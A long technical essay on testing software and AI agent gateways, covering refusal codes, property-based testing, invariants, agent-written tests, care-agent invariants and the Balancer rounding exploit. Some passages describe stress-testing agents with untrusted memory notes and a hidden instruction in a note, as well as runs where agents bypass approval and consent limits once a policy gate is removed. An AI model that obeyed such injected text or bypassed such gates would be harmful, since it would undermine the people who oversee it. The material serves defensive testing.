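A buyer who took the label "Standard" at face value would also assume more testing than Microsoft lists. Standard covers six specifications, but Microsoft lists its own .NET version at Standard with tests for only two of them, and its TypeScript version with tests for three. Neither entry includes the audit specification, which even Baseline requires. The list may be incomplete.

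Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) compares the toolkit with the Agentic Trust Framework, a list of 25 requirements from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It opens by describing itself as an internal self-assessment, "NOT a validated certification or third-party audit", and tells organisations to have qualified auditors make their own assessments. The warning is appropriate because the document assesses each requirement by naming the source files that contain the relevant function. The kill switch requirement, for example, counts as fully met because the toolkit has a file with a kill switch in it. An auditor can use this to find the code, but it doesn't show that the switch can stop a running agent.

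The totals in the summary also disagree with the individual entries, which show 19 requirements fully met and 6 partly met, rather than 18 and 7. This is probably because the list of gaps has seven rows, the last of which concerns a weakness in the .NET package rather than one of the 25 requirements. The error makes the toolkit look slightly worse than the entries do, so it doesn't appear self-serving. An outside reader who had to sign the document would probably have caught it. The discussion of audits covers how far an examiner's independence matters beyond such errors.

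### Why the system refused, and whether it really did

The G-3 test was inconclusive because the tester couldn't tell a refusal for an old approval from a refusal for a missing one. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a gateway between AI agents and a company's applications, addresses this problem by making the reason for a refusal part of the specification. Every denial must carry a code from a stable list, such as `agent.token_invalid` for a bad credential or `agent.scope_denied` for a missing permission. The gateway must also check its conditions in a fixed order and return the code for the first one that fails. A test case can then list the exact expected code, and a refusal with the wrong code counts as a failure.

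With the codes in place, a tester can work from outside the application, sending requests over the network with an ordinary agent's credential and no access to the application's database. To test revocation, an administrator cancels a credential, and the tester tries it at every address the gateway offers, including the one that lists the available tools. Each address should return the same denial code. To test protection against duplicates, the tester sends one write request twice with the same identifying key and checks that it runs only once.

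Condition 4 of the payment gateway, that the approval is for exactly this payee and amount, also has a counterpart in OpenPort. OpenPort's gateway can compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, from the action, its details and a summary of its likely effects. Where the policy requires it, a later request to carry out the action must include the same hash. If the agent has changed the amount since the hash was computed, the hashes differ and the gateway must refuse. A tester can check this by changing one digit of the amount and looking for `agent.preflight_mismatch`.

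OpenPort makes such tests fairly safe to run, because a write request normally produces only a draft for a person to approve. A tester can ask to delete a transaction without actually deleting it. Carrying out an approved draft needs separate tests.

Zhu and colleagues group the requirements into layers (basic responses, authorisation, writes and resistance to abuse) and openly report the limits of their first release's tests. The tests in version 0.1.0 cover five of nine representative properties, including refusal of callers without credentials and approval of drafts. A sixth, the limit on request rates, is tested in the component but not in the whole gateway. There are no dedicated tests yet for protection against duplicates, completeness of the audit log, or an optional check that nothing relevant has changed between approval and execution. The tests confirm that the gateway produces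 a hash, but they assert only three distinct denial codes, which don't include the one for a mismatched hash. The release passes all its tests, including 80 malformed requests that caused no server errors. These results support the claim that it "passes the core profile at version 0.1.0", but not the much broader claim that it "conforms to OpenPort".

The gateway supplies the reason code, so the tester still has to check the real effect, just as a tester who sees the message "refused" has to check the bank balance. Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026) do this in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* by counting how often the tool ran and separately reading the stored records. They test Touba, a programming language for agents in which the program declares who may use which tool. Each test pairs a forbidden proposal with a permitted control that differs in one respect.

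| Forbidden proposal | What the tester found | Permitted control |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinating agent tries to enter an invoice itself, though only its specialist may | Refused; the tool ran 0 times and the register stayed empty | The coordinator passes the job to the specialist: one entry |
| A person has approved the job, but the tool lacks permission to write | Failed; 0 runs, journal empty | The same job with the permission restored: one entry |
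| An agent tries a second entry under a limit of one tool call | Refused; 1 run, first entry intact | The same proposals under a limit of two: two entries |

The second pair tests a case that a tester might easily skip. A person's approval and a permission to write are separate conditions, and a careless implementation could treat the approval as satisfying both. In another variant, Lo and colleagues gave access to a secret credential to the coordinator instead of the specialist, which needed it, and the runtime again stopped the job before the tool ran.

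The third control also shows a limit of the specification. Both entries were for the same invoice, and the runtime correctly allowed the second because the rule restricts only the number of calls and doesn't prohibit duplicates. A company that wants each invoice entered only once would need another rule and a test for it.

Lo and colleagues scripted the agent's proposals in all three pairs, so the tests don't measure how often a real language model would try such things. They also ran seven business tasks with seven live models, and 490 of the 1,225 runs used Touba. Touba recorded no refusals by the permission checks in those 490 runs, so these runs don't test the guard, however many tasks the agents completed.

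Planting violations in this way is becoming common. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, tested each mechanism of a control layer for programming assistants with 10 to 20 injected violations. A table in the paper lists the evidence for each claim beside what the author doesn't claim, which for these tests is "outcome superiority". That seems the right way to report them, because such tests show only that a mechanism catches violations its developer thought of. As with SAGE-Fin, the same people wrote the rules, the software and the expected answers.

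### NIST's tests for hash functions

Suites for AI agents are new, and their weaknesses might lessen with age. Cryptographic software offers an older example, since the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested it for decades. The software it tests includes hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. The conditions for testing them are close to ideal. A public standard determines every bit of the correct fingerprint for every message, and the company that wrote the software neither writes the expected answers nor certifies its own software. NIST publishes sample tests for informal use but states that running them does not replace official validation.

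The testing is also thorough in some respects. *ACVP SHA3 and SHAKE JSON Specification* (Celi, 2026) describes the current tests for the SHA-3 family of hash functions. Some use random messages with lengths chosen to exercise partial, single and multiple blocks. Another, the Monte Carlo test, starts from one message and hashes each result in turn, 100,000 times in all, with 100 intermediate results to report. One wrong bit at any step would almost certainly make every later result wrong.

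Even so, the suite missed a serious fault. Mouha and Celi (2020), in *Extending NIST's CAVP Testing of Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, reported that the hash functions in CoreCrypto, Apple's cryptographic library, went into an infinite loop when given a message of about 4 gibibytes (2<sup>32</sup> bytes) or more. In Tretmans's terms, the library was silent where the specification required an output. Trying one such message would have revealed the fault, but NIST's programme tested no message longer than 65,535 bits, roughly 8 kilobytes, and the fault began at messages more than half a million times as long. The Monte Carlo test's 100,000 hashes could not reveal it either, because every message in the chain is short.

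Programs that keep a length in a 32-bit counter tend to go wrong at 2<sup>32</sup> bytes (4 gibibytes), because the counter can only hold values up to 4,294,967,295, one less than 2<sup>32</sup>. A tester who saw a 32-bit length in the code would know to test that size. NIST's tests deliberately don't examine the code, since the standard permits any procedure that gives the right output. Mouha, Raunak and colleagues warned in *Finding Bugs in Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, an earlier study of code from the competition that produced SHA-3, that faults in such software can stay unnoticed for a very long time. A wrong fingerprint looks just as random as a right one, so users have no reason to complain.

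Mouha and Celi proposed a Large Data Test, and NIST has adopted it. For SHA-3, Celi's specification offers messages of 1, 2, 4 or 8 gibibytes. To avoid transferring files that large, the server sends a short piece of data with an instruction to repeat it up to the full length. Many libraries accept a message either whole or in instalments. The specification requires a library that offers both methods to take the large message in a single call, because a library that received 4 gibibytes in small instalments might never have to handle a large length.

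The new test is optional, however. According to the April 2026 draft, it is available "by special request", and the ordinary tests still stop at 65,536 bits. A supplier can therefore pass the required SHA-3 tests without anyone having tried a longer message, so a buyer who cares about long messages has to ask whether the supplier requested the extra test.

A payment gateway could have the same kind of fault. Suppose the gate stores the day's total as a 32-bit count of cents, while the instruction to the bank carries the exact amount Rao typed. The count returns to zero at 42,949,672.96 euros. If Rao requests 42,949,700 euros and Weiss approves, the gate adds only 27.04 euros to the 20,000 already released. The recorded total is then 20,027.04 euros, well under 50,000, so the gate releases the payment. The G-5 test would still pass every time, because its 2,001 euros are too few to make the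 count return to zero.

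## Property-based tests

The G-5 test tries only the amounts that its author chose. In a property-based test, the author instead writes a rule that should hold for every input of some kind, and a program called a generator produces the inputs. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) described the tool that made the method popular. The tool tests Haskell programs, and most programming languages now have a similar one, such as Hypothesis for Python.

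### From a rule to a small counterexample

A QuickCheck user writes a rule as a short function that returns true or false. One of Claessen and Hughes's examples is that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. QuickCheck then generates 100 random lists and applies the rule to each. If every result is true, it reports that the program passed 100 tests. Otherwise it prints the list that broke the rule. A counterexample shows that either the program or the rule is wrong, and Claessen and Hughes found that it was sometimes the rule.

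Most rules apply only to inputs that meet some condition. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the general form:

∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here X is the set of possible inputs, pre(x) is the precondition, f(x) is the program's output, and P is the rule. The test checks a sample of X, using P as the oracle. Instead of writing down the right answer for each input, the tester has to find a rule that covers them all. In 16 of the 30 interviews reported in *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024), developers at the trading firm Jane Street said that writing such rules slowed them down.

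Random counterexamples tend to be long and full of irrelevant detail. Most tools therefore shrink them by trying smaller versions of the failing input, keeping any version that still fails, and stopping when no smaller version they try fails. The original QuickCheck lacked shrinking, which Andy Gill, an early user, added. Hypothesis shrinks automatically, but in some other tools the user writes the shrinking steps. One Jane Street developer warned that these steps can easily break a precondition, making the test fail for the wrong reason.

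The range of random amounts determines whether they would expose the gateway's overflow. With 20,000 euros already released, a generator that draws amounts evenly up to 100 million euros triggers the fault about once in 1,000 payments, while one that stops at 50,000 euros never does.

### Sequences of actions

Many of the gateway's possible faults depend on the order of events. In stateful testing, the generator produces sequences of actions, and the test checks the rule as each sequence unfolds. Claessen and Hughes did an early version of this with electronic circuits that have memory, checking a rule over a series of inputs. For the gateway, take the rule that money leaves only for exactly the payee and amount that somebody approved, with one payment per approval:

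```
for every sequence of actions:
    start a fresh test gateway
    approved = nothing
    for each action in the sequence:
        if the action is "approve":
            approved = payee and amount now in the request
        perform the action on the gateway
        if money has left the account:
            check that the payee and amount paid equal approved
            approved = nothing
```

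The test uses the variable `approved` to record what the approver saw, separately from anything the gateway stores. To keep the example small, the test handles one payment at a time and ignores new requests while one is open. It also assumes that the approver is always a different person with the right role. Adding the approval's age and the day's total would make the rule a compound invariant.

Suppose a fault in the gateway leaves an approval valid after the request is edited. A generated sequence might expose the fault but include unnecessary steps. Rao asks for release before there is anything to release, then requests 7,316 euros. Weiss approves twice. Rao edits the amount to 2,954 euros, then to 8,120, and asks for release. The gateway pays 8,120 euros and the check fails. Shrinking could reduce this to four steps: request 1 euro, approve, edit to 2 euros, release. The failure disappears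 if any of the four is missing, so a developer can see from the short version what went wrong.

### What a thousand passes are worth

Suppose the generator produces sequences of four actions, choosing each with equal probability from request, approve, edit and release. Only one of the possible sequences exposes the fault, and its probability is (1/4)<sup>4</sup> = 1/256. The chance that N independent sequences all miss it is (255/256)<sup>N</sup>. For 1,000 sequences this is about 2 per cent, so a clean run would be fairly good evidence against this particular fault. For 100 sequences, the default number of cases in both QuickCheck and Hypothesis, it is about 68 per cent.

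Now suppose the gateway cancels the approval after every edit except one that sets the amount to exactly 10,000 euros. If the generator draws whole amounts evenly from 1 to 10,000, the chance that a sequence exposes the fault falls to 1 in 2,560,000. A run of 10,000 sequences, ten times as many as before, has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of exposing it, so even if every sequence passes, the tester has almost no evidence about this fault.

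A different generator changes these figures far more than extra runs do:

| When the fault appears | Generator | Chance per sequence | Sequences for a 98% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After any edit | Four actions, drawn evenly | 1 in 256 | 1,000 |
| After any edit | Eight actions, drawn evenly | About 1 in 14 | About 50 |
| After any edit | Four actions, weighted | 1 in 8 | 30 |
| Only at 10,000 euros | Four actions and the amount, drawn evenly | 1 in 2,560,000 | About 10 million |
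| Only at 10,000 euros | Four actions and the amount, weighted | About 1 in 160 | About 620 |

The weighted generator always starts with a request, then gives a probability of one half to approving, then to editing, then to asking for release. A tester could design it without knowing about the fault, because condition 4 already gives a reason to test changes between approval and release. Half the time, the generator draws the amount from a list of ten figures that matter in the company's rules, including 10,000. If 10,000 weren't on the list, each sequence would have a 1 in 160,000 chance of finding the fault, and 10,000 sequences would find it only about 6 per cent of the time.

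A report that "all 10,000 sequences passed" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the generator chose them. Depending on the generator, those passes could almost rule out the fault at 10,000 euros or provide almost no evidence about it.

### Passes that check nothing

A precondition can skew the inputs without anyone noticing. Claessen and Hughes used QuickCheck to test a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded the unsorted ones. Every list of length 0 or 1 is sorted, but only half of the lists of length 2 are, and the share keeps falling as lists get longer. The function passed 100 tests, but 43 of them inserted a number into an empty list. In a similar run, only 19 of the 100 lists had more than one element. An insertion function that works only for very short lists could pass many of these tests.

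QuickCheck stops after 1,000 candidates by default, so a strict precondition can also leave it with too few test cases. It then reports how many it ran, for example 64, and the user has to decide whether that is enough.

Claessen and Hughes got misleading results when they tested a program for unification, which looks for values of variables that make two expressions equal. Most of their rules applied only when such values existed. For random expressions, that happened mainly when one of the two was a lone variable, which is the easy case. The program passed every test, but over 95 per cent of the cases were easy ones, and Claessen and Hughes called the result "a false sense of security". They then wrote a generator that replaces different parts of one expression with variables to produce a pair that can usually be made equal. The share of easy cases fell to between 20 and 25 per cent.

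The gateway property has the same weakness, even though it has no explicit precondition, because its check runs only when money leaves. Only 12 of the 256 possible sequences of four actions lead a correct gateway to pay anything, so about 953 of every 1,000 sequences end without reaching the check. A gateway that refuses everything never reaches it and passes all 1,000. These passes are vacuous because the situation the test was meant to check never arose.

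The simplest remedy is to label and count the generated cases. QuickCheck has commands for this, which Claessen and Hughes used to discover their own trivial cases. For the gateway, useful labels would be "money left" and "release attempted after an approval and an edit". With the evenly drawn generator, the second label would appear about four times in 1,000 sequences, so the tester would see that the edit rule had hardly come up. The tester can also make the run fail if a label appears too rarely. A gateway that refuses everything would then fail, because "money left" would never appear. A second property, that every properly approved payment within the limits leaves, would catch such a gateway more directly and serve as the permitted control.

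Hypothesis offers similar labels. In April 2026 its developers released a corpus of 28,928 tests from 1,529 code repositories. They say it records whether each generated case passed, failed or was filtered out, so researchers can now study how much of a typical test's input never reaches the check.

Discarding cases can also hide wrong refusals. Naziri and colleagues describe a test of the PostgreSQL database that discards any query the server rejects, so it can find wrong answers but not valid queries that the server rejected. A tester of the gateway would likewise miss wrong refusals if they discarded every refused release on the assumption that the generated request must have been improper.

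### Oracles that repeat the mistake

In the pseudocode, the test keeps its own record of what Weiss approved. Using the gateway's approval check instead would save a few lines, but the faulty gateway would still report a valid approval after the edit, and the test would pass however many sequences it ran. The test would miss the fault in the same way, though less visibly, if a tester wrote a separate model of the gateway by reading its code and assumed that its handling of edits was intended.

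The risk is smaller if the model comes from the documentation. Naziri and colleagues give an example from cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times. An AI agent wrote a 92-line model based on the program's manual, and the test compared the model's schedule with the one printed by cronie's listing tool. According to the manual, one setting runs a job every second day of the week starting from Sunday, so the job must not run on a Monday. For a window starting on a Sunday, the tool also listed a run at midnight on Monday. A model copied from the tool's code would probably have listed it too.

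Many testers use another program as the oracle. In 17 of the 30 Jane Street interviews, developers described comparing the software with a reference version, the most common kind of property they mentioned. The comparison works well if the two versions were written separately, and better if somebody has proved the reference correct. It works less well when they share code, as the two server functions in the PostgreSQL test may. That test still found a query on which the functions disagreed.

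### Searching for a failure

Coverage-guided tools record which parts of the program each input reaches. When an input reaches a new part, the tool saves it and tries variations of it, rather than drawing every case independently. For the gateway, a sequence that begins with request and approve would reach code that most sequences don't. If the tool saves it and adds two random actions, the chance of edit and then release is 1 in 16, compared with 1 in 256 for getting the whole sequence from four random actions. This helps most when few inputs meet the precondition. However, *MUTAGEN* points out that such tools still rely largely on chance and can spend their effort on the wrong inputs, and it proposes trying the variations exhaustively. Coverage also doesn't guide the tool towards the amount of 10,000 euros unless the program has a separate branch for it.

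A search can also vary the conditions under which the system runs. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, propose doing this for groups of AI agents. The search looks for the smallest disturbance δ that makes a run break a rule:

minimise cost(δ), subject to: the run under δ breaks at least one rule

A disturbance might be a reworded request, a tool that responds late or with stale data, or an untrusted note in an agent's memory. Each disturbance gets a score that rises with the amount of text changed, the number of faults triggered and the size of the changes to tools' responses. A limit on the score keeps disturbances small and realistic. When the search finds a failure, it saves the random seed, the tools' responses and the disturbance so that developers can replay the failure and check for it after each change to the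 system.

Such a search of the gateway might find that losing one reply from the approvals database just before release makes the gate fall back on an approval it had stored earlier. No sequence of the four ordinary actions would show this, because none of them includes a lost reply. Because the disturbance is small, the owners would also learn that an everyday network fault is enough to release the money. If the search finds nothing, they learn less, since a better search or a larger budget might still succeed. Paduraru and colleagues report no experiments yet, so it isn't known how often the method would find faults that plain random testing misses.

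### How well the tests find faults

In 10 of the 30 interviews at Jane Street, developers said property-based tests had found bugs that other methods missed. In 11, they said they didn't think as hard as they should about whether their tests were effective, and some of these had stopped improving a property once it had caught a couple of bugs. One developer recalled a bug in published code that a property had missed because the generator never produced the relevant case. Seven described adding bugs on purpose to see whether their tests would catch them, which is a good check on the generator and oracle together. These are recollections from one company, mostly from people who like the method, and the interviewers research it themselves, as Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge.

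For *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) collected 426 Python programs that use Hypothesis and ran mutation testing on 40 projects. In mutation testing, a tool makes small artificial changes to a program and counts how many of them cause a test to fail. The average property-based test caught about 50 times as many changes as the average unit test, which usually checks a few chosen examples. The comparison is per test, and one property-based test runs many inputs, so a team that switched methods would not necessarily find 50 times as many faults.

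Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of inputs. Of the changes that the tests caught, 76 per cent showed up within the first 20 inputs. This fits the gateway arithmetic, since a fault that a generator reaches easily shows up early, and one that it seldom reaches may not show up at all. The figure excludes changes that the tests missed, so it is not a reason to stop at 20.

The results for different kinds of property are less encouraging for rules about refusal. Tests that look for exceptions, check types or check that a collection includes an item were over 19 times as effective as other kinds. But a gateway that pays an edited amount raises no exception and returns a result of the right type. Its owners need to test the approval rule itself, and such a test may be less effective than the average property-based test.

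Finding good properties is hard, so researchers have tried giving the job to AI agents. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, ran an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote Hypothesis tests and examined each failure before reporting it. It produced 984 bug reports for about $5,500. One was about a function in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, that sometimes returned negative random numbers when it should return only non-negative ones.

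Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of the reports by hand and judged 28 to be valid, so 44 per cent were false (95 per cent confidence interval: 30 to 58 per cent). They considered only 16 of the 50 both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. The true share of false reports among all 984 is probably higher, because they drew the sample after setting aside the fifth that a language model had scored lowest. The two reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the cases, with agreement of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the reports helped a good deal, as 18 of the 21 with the top score under a later rubric were valid.

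Maintainers merged fixes for three of the five reports they were sent. Another report was about a function for calculating the date of Easter, which sometimes returned a day that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intentional, because the function also handles the older Julian calendar. An agent that infers rules from code and documentation can't always tell a fault from a deliberate choice. The owners of a payment gateway would have to settle such questions themselves, since only they know which payments they meant to forbid.

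Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent with the newer Claude Opus 5 on ten larger programs, including databases, compilers and the remote-login software OpenSSH. Its tests produced 627 distinct failures. The researchers sampled 30 of them and found that 9 were genuine, or 30 per cent (interval 17 to 48 per cent). This rate is not directly comparable with the 56 per cent in the earlier study, because Maaz and colleagues sampled reports that the agent had already judged to be bugs, while Naziri and colleagues sampled from all the distinct failures that appeared when they reran the finished tests with fresh random inputs.

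The reports that Naziri and colleagues sent to maintainers did better. Of the 180 they filed, 44 duplicated bugs that others had reported independently. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected only 3. The other 68 were awaiting an answer, and maintainers may well reply sooner to the convincing ones. Most of the bugs were wrong results rather than crashes. This matters for governance rules because a forbidden payment usually looks like a normal result, so tools that look only for crashes would miss it. Such tools are better at finding crashes, though. On the compilers, one of them found 23 and the agent found 4.

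Neither study can show how many faults the agents missed, because nobody knows how many the programs contain. To measure missed faults, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries for *PBT-Bench*. They chose bugs that ordinary random inputs would almost never trigger. Agents had to work out the rule from the documentation and write a generator aimed at inputs that would reveal a violation. About a quarter of the bugs appear only over a sequence of calls or when a test compares several runs.

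When told to use Hypothesis, the models found 42 to 83 per cent of the planted bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81 per cent, but when told more generally to write a failing test, it stopped after exposing one bug. The researchers made the benchmark deliberately hard by dropping or redesigning problems that two reference models had solved completely, and newer models may do better. But every planted bug had to break a documented rule, so the benchmark leaves out faults in behaviour that the documentation doesn't mention.

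## Compound invariants

The stateful test of the payment gateway checked one rule, or invariant, after every action. An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state a system can reach, or at every step it can take. A tester can look for violations by generating sequences of actions, but has to choose the condition first. A badly chosen condition can hold in every sequence even when the gateway pays out money it should have kept.

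### States, steps and traces

Invariants differ in how much of a run a tester must see to check them.

| Kind | What it constrains | Gateway example |
|---|---|---|
| State invariant | A single moment | The total released today is at most 50,000 euros |
| Step invariant | The moments just before and after one action | Editing a request removes its approval |
| Trace invariant | The whole run so far | No approval ever covers two payments |

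One snapshot of the database is enough to check the daily total, and two are enough to check an edit. Checking the rule about approvals requires the history, because hours and many other actions may separate two payments under the same approval. If the gateway also records how many payments each approval has covered, the rule becomes a state invariant: no count is above one. One snapshot is then enough, but the check depends on the gateway keeping the count correctly.

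A small tolerance at each step can become a large one over a trace. *Formal State-Machine Models for Uniswap v3 Concentrated-Liquidity AMMs* (2025) works this out for automated exchanges, which must round because they calculate in whole numbers. If one trade can shift a supposedly constant quantity by at most B, n trades can shift it by at most nB. Suppose the gateway also converts currencies and may overpay by up to half a cent each time. A supplier who split an invoice into 100,000 payments could collect up to 500 euros extra.

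### Inductive invariants

An invariant is inductive if it is true at the start and every step preserves it. Writing I for the invariant and s′ for the state that follows s, the two requirements are:

Start(s) ⇒ I(s)

I(s) and Step(s, s′) ⇒ I(s′)

An invariant I is inductive if it holds in every initial state and every step from a state that satisfies I leads to a state that also satisfies I. Together, these two requirements cover runs of any length, which is why proofs about software rely on inductive invariants. The second requirement applies to every state that satisfies I, including states the system can never reach, so a true invariant can fail to be inductive.

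An example gateway handles one request and stores the current amount, the amount Weiss saw when she approved, and a flag showing whether the approval still counts. An edit changes the current amount and clears the flag. A release pays the current amount if the flag is set, and closes the request. The invariant "any amount paid equals the amount Weiss saw" is true in every run.

The invariant holds in a state where Weiss saw 4,000 euros, the current amount is 4,400, the flag is set and the gateway has paid nothing. After a release, the gateway has paid 4,400 euros and the invariant is false. The gateway can't reach the first state, because editing the amount would have cleared the flag, but the invariant doesn't include that fact.

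Adding "while the flag is set, the current amount equals the amount Weiss saw" strengthens the invariant enough that every step preserves it. The flag starts clear, so the added condition holds at the start. Approval sets the flag and records the current amount, so the two amounts agree. An edit clears the flag. A release happens only when the flag is set, so it pays the amount Weiss saw.

The stronger version also helps testers, because the added condition fails as soon as a faulty edit leaves the flag set, before any money moves. Of the 256 possible sequences of four actions, only one releases an unapproved amount, but 12 produce an outdated approval at some point. However, testers must be able to read the gateway's stored flag to check the added condition, while the original test required only the bank account and their own notes.

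### Joining the gateway's conditions

A compound invariant joins several conditions across components or steps, so checking each condition separately is not enough to verify the invariant. The phrase is descriptive and isn't a settled technical term.

Suppose separate parts of the gateway check the requester's role, whether an approval exists, how old it is and the day's total, and each part passes its own tests. Rao requests 4,000 euros for Harbour Supplies, and Weiss approves the request at 10:00. Rao changes the amount to 4,400 euros at 11:00 and asks for release at 15:00.

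| Check at 15:00 | Answer |
|---|---|
| May Rao request payments? | Yes |
| Has someone else approved this request? | Yes, Weiss |
| Is the approval less than 24 hours old? | Yes, it is five hours old |
| Is the day's total within 50,000 euros? | Yes, it would be 24,400 |

All four checks return correct answers, yet the gateway releases an amount that nobody approved. Further tests of these checks would not reveal the fault, because none of them compares what Weiss saw with what the gateway is about to release.

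The invariant that catches it is "every released payment matches, in payee and amount, a valid approval by someone else". In full, every release needs an approval that:

- names the same payee and the same amount;
- comes from someone who did not set either of them;
- is less than 24 hours old at the moment of release;
- has not already covered another payment.

The words "someone else" need a careful definition. If Weiss changes the payee on Rao's request and then approves it, the approver and the requester are different people, but Weiss has approved her own payment.

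A tester needs several records to check the invariant on a finished trace. The approval must include a copy of the payee and amount that Weiss saw. If it stores only the request number, a tester who looks up the request after the edit will find 4,400 euros, and the approval will appear to match the payment. The edit history must show who set each value, and each release must name the approval it used. The staff directory must link user accounts to people, or Rao's second account will count as a different person. The amount paid should come from the bank's statement.

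### How compound invariants fail

Software can pass a suite that includes this invariant and still have a serious fault, for instance because the tests never exercise part of the invariant. If every edit in the suite changes the amount and none changes the payee, a gateway that compares only amounts will pass, and Rao could redirect an approved payment to her own account. Measuring condition coverage can reveal such gaps.

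An invariant with a condition can also pass vacuously. "If someone edits an approved payment, it needs a new approval" is true of every run in which nobody edits an approved payment. The same problem can occur in the checking code. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which one AI model audits another's research work against a written rulebook. A review of the system's code found a check on the rulebook that "could never fire", and Dong and Chen have since fixed it.

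One failure can also mask another. If a test changes the amount and then waits 25 hours before asking for release, the age check refuses the payment, so the tester learns nothing about the amount check. Dong and Chen wrote their software to prevent similar masking. A script can block a piece of work while the AI auditor's report on that work is invalid, perhaps because the report cites no rule. If the software recorded only "blocked", nobody would notice the invalid report, so it refers such cases to a person. A regression test covers this combination.

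Invariants can hold for each component but not for the whole. Suppose the approvals service works in dollars and the payments service in euros. The approvals service never alters an approved figure, and the payments service always pays exactly the figure it receives. If Weiss approves 4,000 dollars, the payments service pays out 4,000 euros.

Finally, the list of invariants may omit the one that matters. Passing tests can't reveal the omission, because every invariant on the list may really hold.

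### Five invariants for dementia care

Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, wrote a list of invariants for AI agents that help coordinate care at home, for example by sending reminders or chasing test results. A language model proposes each action, and a conventional program permits, defers or denies it. The architecture has to satisfy five invariants:

| Invariant | Requirement |
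|---|---|
| V1, provenance | Every decision cites its evidence and one version of the stored care information |
| V2, authority | No action exceeds the limits on consent, role, purpose, data quality and type of action |
| V3, human control | Certain actions need a person's approval; the system denies others, such as changing medication; emergency authority is fixed in advance |
| V4, idempotency and closure | A repeated message never repeats an action, and every accepted task ends in a verified outcome or stays visibly open |
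| V5, state integrity | Outdated or contradictory information leads to rejection, a question or a handover, never a silent overwrite |

Medda and Gong derived their test traces from documented problems and obligations. In a US study by Kern and colleagues, for example, 18 per cent of 88 respondents reported that nobody had properly followed up test results. Medda and Gong drew from this the requirement that sending a message doesn't count as completing the task, then wrote a trace in which a delayed result must end with an acknowledgement on record. Other traces come from rules on consent, failures of care services and known hazards of networked software, such as duplicate messages. Each of the 18 traces has one principal requirement.

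Each trace has a single oracle that combines several conditions. The run must end in the listed state, make no forbidden tool calls, repeat no action and meet any requirement specific to the trace, such as keeping an unanswered task open. Checking only the final state would miss a run that contacted the wrong relative before reaching the right result.

The full architecture passed all 18 traces. A simple system that maps events to fixed actions passed two, and a planner without memory passed one. These comparisons are less informative than they look, because the two simpler systems lack the records that the oracles require. Neither saves the tool's outcome, so neither can close a task even when the tool succeeds.

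Medda and Gong learned more by removing one component at a time from the full system:

| Component removed | Traces passed | Forbidden calls | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event history | 17 | 0 | A repeated alert caused a second action |
| Care plan and consent records | 16 | 2 | The system contacted people it had no permission to contact |
| List of open tasks | 12 | 0 | All six unresolved tasks disappeared |
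| Record of outcomes | 12 | 0 | No task closed, and a finished one started again |
| Policy gate | 13 | 5 | Actions bypassed limits on approval, consent, role and data quality |
| Version check | 16 | 0 | The system accepted two outdated changes |

Four of the six damaged systems made no forbidden calls, so a suite that counted only forbidden calls would have rated them as highly as the full system. The oracles detected the loss of each component, but the evidence for some components is limited because only one trace depended on the event history and two on the version check.

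Parts of the five invariants may be untested. None of the reported measures covers whether decisions cite their evidence, so the 18 passes offer little support for V1. The three traces that end in denial concern withdrawn consent, a mismatched recipient and an instruction hidden in a note, and none is a request to change medication. The nearest case, a conflict between prescriptions, ends in a handover to a professional. The part of V3 that denies requests to change medication may therefore hold only because no trace contains such a request.

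The list also has no traces that combine hazards. One trace tests a fallback when the usual service is unavailable, and another tests withdrawn consent. If the fallback is to call the patient's daughter, and the patient has withdrawn consent to contact her, a fallback routine that skips the consent check could pass both traces and still make the call. Medda and Gong plan to vary the order of events in later tests. They describe the present result as internal consistency rather than coverage of real-world variation, which is fair because they wrote the requirements, the traces and the software themselves.

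### The Balancer loss

Balancer is an exchange that runs as programs, called contracts, on several blockchains. Customers trade against pools of tokens, and the people who supply the tokens own shares in the pools. On 3 November 2025, attackers emptied many of these pools through sequences of trades, each of which the contracts accepted.

Estimates of the loss vary. On the day of the hack, Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) cited a security firm's estimate of about $128 million. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the loss at over $125 million, including losses from projects that had copied Balancer's code. According to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, Balancer's review put the total at $121.1 million, with $45.7 million "protected or recovered". The $45.7 million includes $19.3 million that Balancer protected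 by pausing pools, so the amount recovered was about $26 million.

The cause was a rounding error. In one calculation, the contracts rounded a figure down when they should have rounded it up, which slightly favoured the trader. The developers had written in a code comment that they expected the effect to be minimal. An error of one unit is negligible in a pool of ten million units, but it is 5 per cent of a pool of 20. The attackers temporarily reduced the pools to very small balances and traded repeatedly, so the errors became large and added up.

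Four audit firms, including OpenZeppelin, had reviewed parts of the code. OpenZeppelin's Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) explain that the rounding was harmless in the pools their firm audited in 2021, which used the calculation only to adjust for different numbers of decimal places. An earlier version of the comment included a warning that rounding errors could arise if later code replaced the scaling function. Ten days after OpenZeppelin's second audit ended, developers added a type of pool that replaced it. This broke the assumption that had made the unchanged rounding code safe, and the attackers later targeted these pools.

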